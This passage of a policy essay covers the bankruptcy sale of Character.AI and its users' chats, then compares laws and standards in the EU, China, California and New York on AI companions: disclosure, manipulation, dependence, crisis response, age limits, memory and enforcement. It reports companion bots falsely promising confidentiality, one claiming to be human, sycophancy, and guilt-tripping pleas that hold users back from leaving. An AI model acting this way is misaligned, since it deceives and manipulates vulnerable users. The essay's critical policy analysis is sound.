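Regulators can cause the same kind of loss. In July 2026, as China brought in new rules for companion services, companies there suspended companion features. A sudden shutdown may protect people who have not yet formed an attachment but hurt those who have. When the danger is not immediate, it seems better to close a feature to new users first and give existing users notice, a copy of their conversations and time to say goodbye. This gradual approach would be wrong for a chatbot that is encouraging suicide,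 because each extra day puts users at risk.

### The sale of Character.AI

A bankrupt company can hurt its users by shutting down or by selling what they told it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company sell assets under court supervision. It cited high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company planned to close the platform if it found no buyer willing to run it.

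Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The bid excluded the app and the chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

News reports usually give the number of American accounts as 21 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces this figure to company records quoted in Kentucky's complaint, which showed more than 21.6 million accounts created by March 2025. About 2.1 million of these listed an age under 18. The total counts accounts rather than active users, and one person can have several. The number of children is more likely to be too low, because the states say the company lacked adequate age checks and probably recorded many children as adults.

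Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and Washington DC told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions, which together with Bot Mutiny's account come to roughly the following:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthday a user enters
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
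- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy programme
- advertising opt-outs that work on all of a user's devices
- no training of models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to
- a chance for every user to delete their data before the sale
- no misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human

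The chance to delete data is the most useful of these for users who distrust the buyer, because it works even if the buyer later breaks its promises. Removing names would not be an adequate substitute, because a user who has spent months describing a job, a flat and a divorce may be identifiable from the conversations alone.

### Promises of confidentiality

Users had reason to think that their conversations were private. Jones describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports a similar finding from the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. When users asked, a chatbot said it would share nothing without their explicit permission, but the privacy policy allowed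 the company to transfer personal data if it sold the business.

This contradiction could have arisen without anyone intending it. A language model playing a therapist will probably promise confidentiality because therapists do. But the company wrote the policy and offered the characters, so it could have noticed the conflict. Danaher's idea that a companion owes its loyalty to the user applies well here, because the character gained people's trust by promising confidentiality that only the company could provide.

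Character.AI's privacy policy also said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The states treat this as a promise that the sale would break. The company argued that the policy already permitted a transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The policy does have a clause about selling the business, but few people who confide in a chatbot will have read it. The US Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy in July, while it was trying to sell its assets.

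The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise independently on how the sale would affect users' privacy. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) presents this as a victory for the states, though an ombudsman can only advise. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions. Any binding protection would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving the sale.

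### The auction and what remains undecided

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, with an offer of $10 million. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked to keep the bidder's backer secret because disclosure could reveal its investment strategy. The judge required disclosure, and *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. This mattered to users, who could hardly judge whether to leave their conversations with a buyer they could not identify.

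By then, 41 states and Washington DC had objected. They pointed out that the sale covered conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had given flagged users. A risk score may help a company protect someone in distress, but a less scrupulous owner could use it to find people who are easy to exploit. The states said the deal would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

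Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International puts the cash at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a "data buyer". It said adults' chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data.

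Leaving children's accounts out of the sale is a substantial concession, but it has two gaps. The account of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still count as an adult's. The sale also includes the company's AI models, and the company has said it trains models on users' conversations. Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it, and that American regulators have made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Such an order would protect privacy, but if it covered the models that run the characters, it could take away companions that adult users love.

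Some users would be horrified if a stranger acquired their conversations, while others would be devastated to lose a companion that remembers them, so a simple ban on transferring chats is unattractive. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. This seems the fairest solution for adults, because those who want to keep the companion can agree and the conversations of those who never reply stay out of the sale. An opt-in rule would probably lower the sale price, since many inactive users would not answer, but creditors have a weak claim to money that depends on those users not noticing.

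As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed Judge Brendan Shannon's approval, and he was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

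## Laws, standards and guidance for emotionally responsive systems

The judge in the Character.AI case must apply bankruptcy and privacy law that was not written for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework focused on AI companions and that very few countries had proposed legislation. The table shows the main rules in force or proposed.

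| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans in force since February 2025, disclosure duty since August 2026 | AI systems in general |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Companions and general chatbots open to under-18s, among other services |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Services that offer ongoing emotional interaction |
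| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | AI companions |

### Guidance before the laws

French ethics committees had proposed several of these duties years earlier. CNPEN, the national committee for digital ethics, published an opinion on conversational agents in 2021. The CNRS Ethics Committee's *The Phenomenon of Attachment to ‘Social’ Robots* (2024) summarises advice from CNPEN and similar bodies that makers should tell users they are talking to a machine and limit how far they present it as a person. If a robot is meant to change someone's behaviour, for example to get them to drink less, its maker should get their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. The committees also wanted governments to regulate chatbots in toys and "deadbots", which imitate people who have died.

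The CNRS committee COMETS addressed its opinion to publicly funded scientists. It pointed out that their research on hesitations, facial expressions and other human-like features helps companies make robots that people bond with. It recommended training researchers in ethics, questioning the purpose of human-like designs, running large long-term studies in realistic settings, making that research interdisciplinary and independent, and setting up an observatory to collect data on how social robots affect users' emotions and decisions. The call for long-term studies looks especially sensible now that legislators are trying to regulate emotional dependence with little evidence of how it develops.

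IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from an international engineering association, sets out ethical practices for designing and using "emulated empathy", its term for systems that detect or simulate emotional states. The standard is voluntary, but a court or regulator could use it to judge what a careful developer would have done.

### Which systems count

China's Measures apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. They do not mention foreign providers, and the law firm thinks they probably do not apply to services run from abroad.

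Deciding when a conversation becomes emotional is difficult. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test from the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a conversation would qualify by meeting any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotion, the result affects its replies, and it uses a "structured empathetic style". The test suits a robot like Pepper, which has a separate emotion module, better than a language model, which does not. If someone asks a work assistant to tone down an angry email and the model detects the anger, the exchange arguably meets the first two criteria.

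Excluding work assistants avoids that result but leaves a gap, because many people drift into emotional conversations with general chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that it makes no sense for policy to separate AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship. The KIDS Act would put the same duties on both.

A broad definition can also cover too much. Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski, in *Leveling Up Regulation*, warn that the CHAT Act, a bill in the US Senate, could treat video game characters as companions. California exempts game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit material.

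### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a recent law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but not this duty. The Commission has published guidelines on how to comply, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

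Governments differ on when companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI. China requires companion services to tell all users. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always requires one for users the company knows are under 18.

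Disclosure is easy to provide, but an on-screen notice is of little use if the companion claims to be human, as one on the app Nastia did. A good rule would therefore cover what the character says as well as what the app displays.

Even a consistent notice that a system is AI does little to prevent attachment or undue influence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought a reply came from AI trusted it less but were not measurably less influenced by it. The CNRS Ethics Committee observes that people tend to bond with a machine even when they have been explicitly told what it is. Laws that rely mainly on notices may correct users' mistakes about what they are talking to, but they leave the problem of attachment largely unaddressed.

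### Bans on exploiting weakness and reading emotions

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. One ban covers manipulation, and applies only if several conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
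- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Mia's "Don't leave me" would probably not qualify on a single evening. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective tactic kept people talking only about 80 seconds longer. If such pleas kept a grieving widower awake until three every morning and he lost his job, the harm would be significant, but a regulator would still need evidence that the pleas, rather than his grief, were likely to have caused it.

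A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude conditions that anyone can experience, such as loneliness. This is a serious omission for companion chatbots, although the ban on manipulation can still protect lonely people. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

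The AI Omnibus did not strengthen them. It added two bans to Article 5, one on sexual deepfakes made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The evidence supports this ban, because faces are an unreliable guide to feelings, systems can misread some groups more than others, and employees can hardly refuse if their employer wants to measure their mood.

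The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It therefore doesn't cover software that infers sadness from what an employee types, even though language models are now fairly good at this. In most other settings, companies may use emotion recognition if they tell the people exposed to it. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, which will subject them to stricter duties on accuracy and oversight from December 2027. A care home could use a robot that infers emotions from residents' faces, but might have to stop it from doing the same with staff.

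### Limits on designs that create dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating the relationship between users and these systems. Its Measures forbid companies to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push them into harmful decisions. They also forbid designing a service to replace social contact. The rule against excessive catering is close to a legal ban on sycophancy. Researchers can already measure sycophancy, but the Measures do not specify how much agreement is excessive.

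Another, much clearer Chinese rule requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from continuing the conversation to hold the user back. This rules out pleas such as "Don't leave me" as well as hints that the companion has one more thing to say. Companies have little commercial reason to drop such hints on their own. A regulator can easily check compliance by saying goodbye to an app many times and counting how often it tries to continue the conversation.

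The EU's proposal is for children only. Its full name is "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", and the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it as a way to protect minors from risky services while replacing diverging national rules. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. Article 14 contains the main duties for chatbots:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
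- By default, a chatbot must not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones.
- Providers must assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although the smallest companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- Parents must have tools to enable and control access.
- A social network, video platform or game that contains a chatbot must not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make it easy to opt out.

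*Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) explains that the last of these would turn existing guidance into law. The first is new and, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, would not require a regulator to show that a child's behaviour had been distorted in a harmful way.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the kind of case that European regulation of AI companions is meant to address. A companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says that it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. A filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing wrong. Over several months, the child may come to rely on the companion and spend less time with other people.

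Neither the proposal's critics nor its supporters can say exactly where attachment turns into dependence. Article 14 does not ban warmth or human-like language as such, and Zarkos points out that regulators will have to work out how to test for both "likely" and "emotional dependency". A company could honestly report finding no dependence in a two-week test before release, because two weeks is too short for dependence to develop. Roeingh adds that a developer's training can make a model agreeable and make it seem like a friend, and Article 14 does not expressly cover training.

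Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared two styles of written chatbot replies, one friend-like and the other more open about coming from a machine. The adolescents trusted the friend-like replies more and felt closer to them. Those who preferred the friend-like style also tended to report more stress and anxiety and worse family relationships. The experiment measured first impressions, so it cannot show that either style leads to dependence.

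Regulators could avoid much of the difficulty by banning specific behaviours instead of a general outcome. A Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027 uses this approach. Among other things, it targets AI companions that simulate distress or loneliness when a minor tries to end a conversation. Such lists are easier to enforce, but companies can invent unlisted tactics. A sensible law might combine a list with a general duty that covers new tactics.

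Such rules could also take comfort away from lonely people. A teenager with nobody to confide in may value the qualities in a companion that a cautious company would remove. In the trials, companions improved mood more reliably than they reduced loneliness, and warm models produced no better emotional health than cold ones, so the average loss would probably be small. But it could be large for a few people who have no one else, and none of the trials focused on them. This is another reason to ban pleading and guilt-tripping before banning affection.

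### Breaks and crisis response

China requires a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Latham & Watkins list this reminder and a pop-up warning that the content comes from AI among the duties that arise when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. California requires companies to remind users every three hours to take a break, but only if they know the users are minors. New York requires companies to notify adults every three hours too, but they only have to tell users that they are not talking to a human.

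None of the trials tested whether such reminders work. They are harmless and may help someone who has lost track of time. But someone who opens a companion 20 times a day for 15 minutes each time would spend five hours with it without triggering a reminder. Time limits also miss the more important factor if Suh and colleagues are right that problematic use depends more on why people turn to AI than on how often they do.

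California and New York require chatbot companies to have a procedure for referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. California also requires companies to publish the procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. The number of referrals will not show whether the referrals helped or what else the chatbot told those users.

Chinese companies have to do more. They must respond to extreme emotions with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If they detect a threat to life, they must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. As Singer and Sheehan report, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make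 matters worse. Latham & Watkins' account of the final version does not mention a human takeover.

Contacting a relative could save someone who would never have called a helpline. It could also expose a user to the person they fear, such as a husband who is both the emergency contact and the cause of the distress. False alarms would frighten many families.

Any such rule also requires companies to watch for distress. The Chinese draft told providers to assess users' emotions and dependence while protecting their privacy, which is difficult when the assessment itself is intimate. European employers may not infer emotions from workers' faces, while Chinese companion services must look for extreme emotions in their users, though both rules aim to protect people. The Chinese rule would be easier to defend if it also stopped companies from using the results for anything else, such as advertising.

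### Age limits and older users

China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Companies must take steps to identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents can receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

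Under the KIDS Act, children under 13 generally could not hold social media accounts but could use an AI companion with a parent's permission. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks what evidence justifies the difference. A European Parliament committee had earlier proposed a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliamentary Committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025).

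A YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, which Galissaire describes, suggests that parents may struggle with the role. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general chatbots at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought so. About 16% of this age group regularly used AI companions, although most of these services exclude children under 13. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with AI.

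The survey also found that half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed. Unhappy teenagers may be more likely to use companions, as Galissaire acknowledges, so this is weak support for a ban.

In the United States, several bills in Congress would restrict children's access:

- The CHATBOT Act would require a family account for users whom the provider knows to be under 13, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.
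- The GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify users' ages. A Senate committee sent it to the full chamber in May 2026.
- The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safe design, parental settings and independent audits.
- A House bill described by Whitford (2026) would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence.

*States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that states have moved faster. But in 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill stricter than SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, and Newsom feared that it would amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

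The British government plans age checks for sexually explicit chatbot features. The law firm CMS reports criticism that the checks would miss ordinary companion apps, where users create intimate characters themselves. The government has also said it will restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots more widely, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*. The scope of that restriction will depend largely on how "intimate" is defined.

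Opponents of these laws disagree about what should replace them. ITIF, an American technology think tank, prefers parental controls to bans because families differ (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). But Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that mandatory controls also impose a single approach. Controls can also reduce a child's privacy. A 16-year-old who is being hit at home, or who is gay and has not told his parents, has good reason not to want them to read a summary of his conversations.

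Age checks also affect adults, who have to prove that they are not children. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports a warning from the industry group CCIA Europe that the identity data collected would attract criminals. It also quotes Agustín Reyna of BEUC, who says that age verification "is not a silver bullet". The objection about identity data is weaker if a check confirms only that someone is over 18 and keeps no other details, as the Commission's own verification tool is meant to do.

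China's rules for older people are much lighter than those for children. Companies must give older users guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and respond promptly when they ask for help. The draft would also have banned companions from imitating an older user's relatives, but Latham & Watkins do not list this ban among the final requirements. It would have protected a confused woman from believing that her dead son was calling, while preventing a lucid widow from choosing to hear her husband's voice. Age is a poor way to tell these two users apart, so the lighter rule seems better for most older people, though warnings will not help someone who forgets them.

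### Memory and intimate data

The proposed limit on memory is the most disputed part of Article 14. Roeingh explains that the Commission is concerned that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers yesterday's argument or a recurring fear can also seem like someone who knows the child.

Article 14 allows a chatbot to use earlier conversations where safety requires it, because memory can also protect a child. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet, a system with no record of Monday's conversation may simply answer.

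This exception makes sense but creates two problems in practice. The company has to store Monday's conversation in case it matters later, so the child gives up some privacy even if the chatbot doesn't normally use it. A chatbot that asks on Tuesday how she is feeling will also seem to care about her, which may deepen the attachment that the rule is supposed to limit. A partial solution is to keep only a short safety note, delete it after a fixed period and let the system use it only to respond to risk.

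The evidence that memory causes attachment is weaker than the proposal implies. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made a chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend, though the participants were adults and their conversations were short. Privacy is the better argument for the limit. Zarkos notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already governs whether a company may process such data, while Article 14 would govern how a chatbot for minors uses it across conversations.

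China lets chatbots retain information from past conversations but gives users more control over it. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories, and companies generally need explicit consent to share them with third parties. Companies also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. The draft rules had required consent for training on any user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan correctly expected the regulator to soften this requirement because nearly all Chinese developers rely on such data.

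In the United States, the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban profiling minors and targeting advertisements at them, according to congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill's text, published by the US Congress, warns that a chatbot could work advertisements into its replies. A child who has told a companion chatbot that she feels ugly would find it hard to recognise that a face cream it suggests is being advertised to her.

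Privacy law has also produced the best-known penalty against a companion app. Italy's data protection authority, which had ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, fined the company €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and had failed to check ages while claiming to exclude minors. The authority was worried about emotionally fragile users, but it could punish these violations without deciding whether Replika's displays of affection were harmful. It also opened an inquiry into how the company trained its model.

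### Whether anyone will enforce the rules

| Rules | Main penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue for very large platforms |
| China's Interim Measures | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| California's SB 243 | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
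| New York's companion law | Up to $15,000 a day |

China's largest fine equals two days of New York's daily fine, and a big company would barely notice it. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. But the regulator can also order a company to stop offering the service. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that a companion has completed its assessment before listing it. Several companies suspended their companion features in July 2026, so they evidently took the rules seriously despite the small fines.

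Singer and Sheehan contrast this system with California's, which prescribes less and leaves users to sue if something goes wrong. Lawsuits can reveal internal records that a regulator never asked for, but they come after the harm. Few lonely people will sue over an AI companion they love, and a person who has lost friends because of one may not think of himself as a victim.

In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act would also supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act, so governments would not need to create a new agency. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, warns that a single feature could fall under the KIDS Act, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and consumer law at once, so the authorities will have to coordinate. If a social network includes a companion chatbot, one authority could supervise the network and another the chatbot, and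 each might reasonably expect the other to act.

Exempting the smallest companies from monitoring is another weakness. A few people can build a companion app on someone else's model and attract many lonely users, and harms such as dependence appear only after release. Basing the exemption on user numbers instead of company size would still spare services with few users but cover apps like these.
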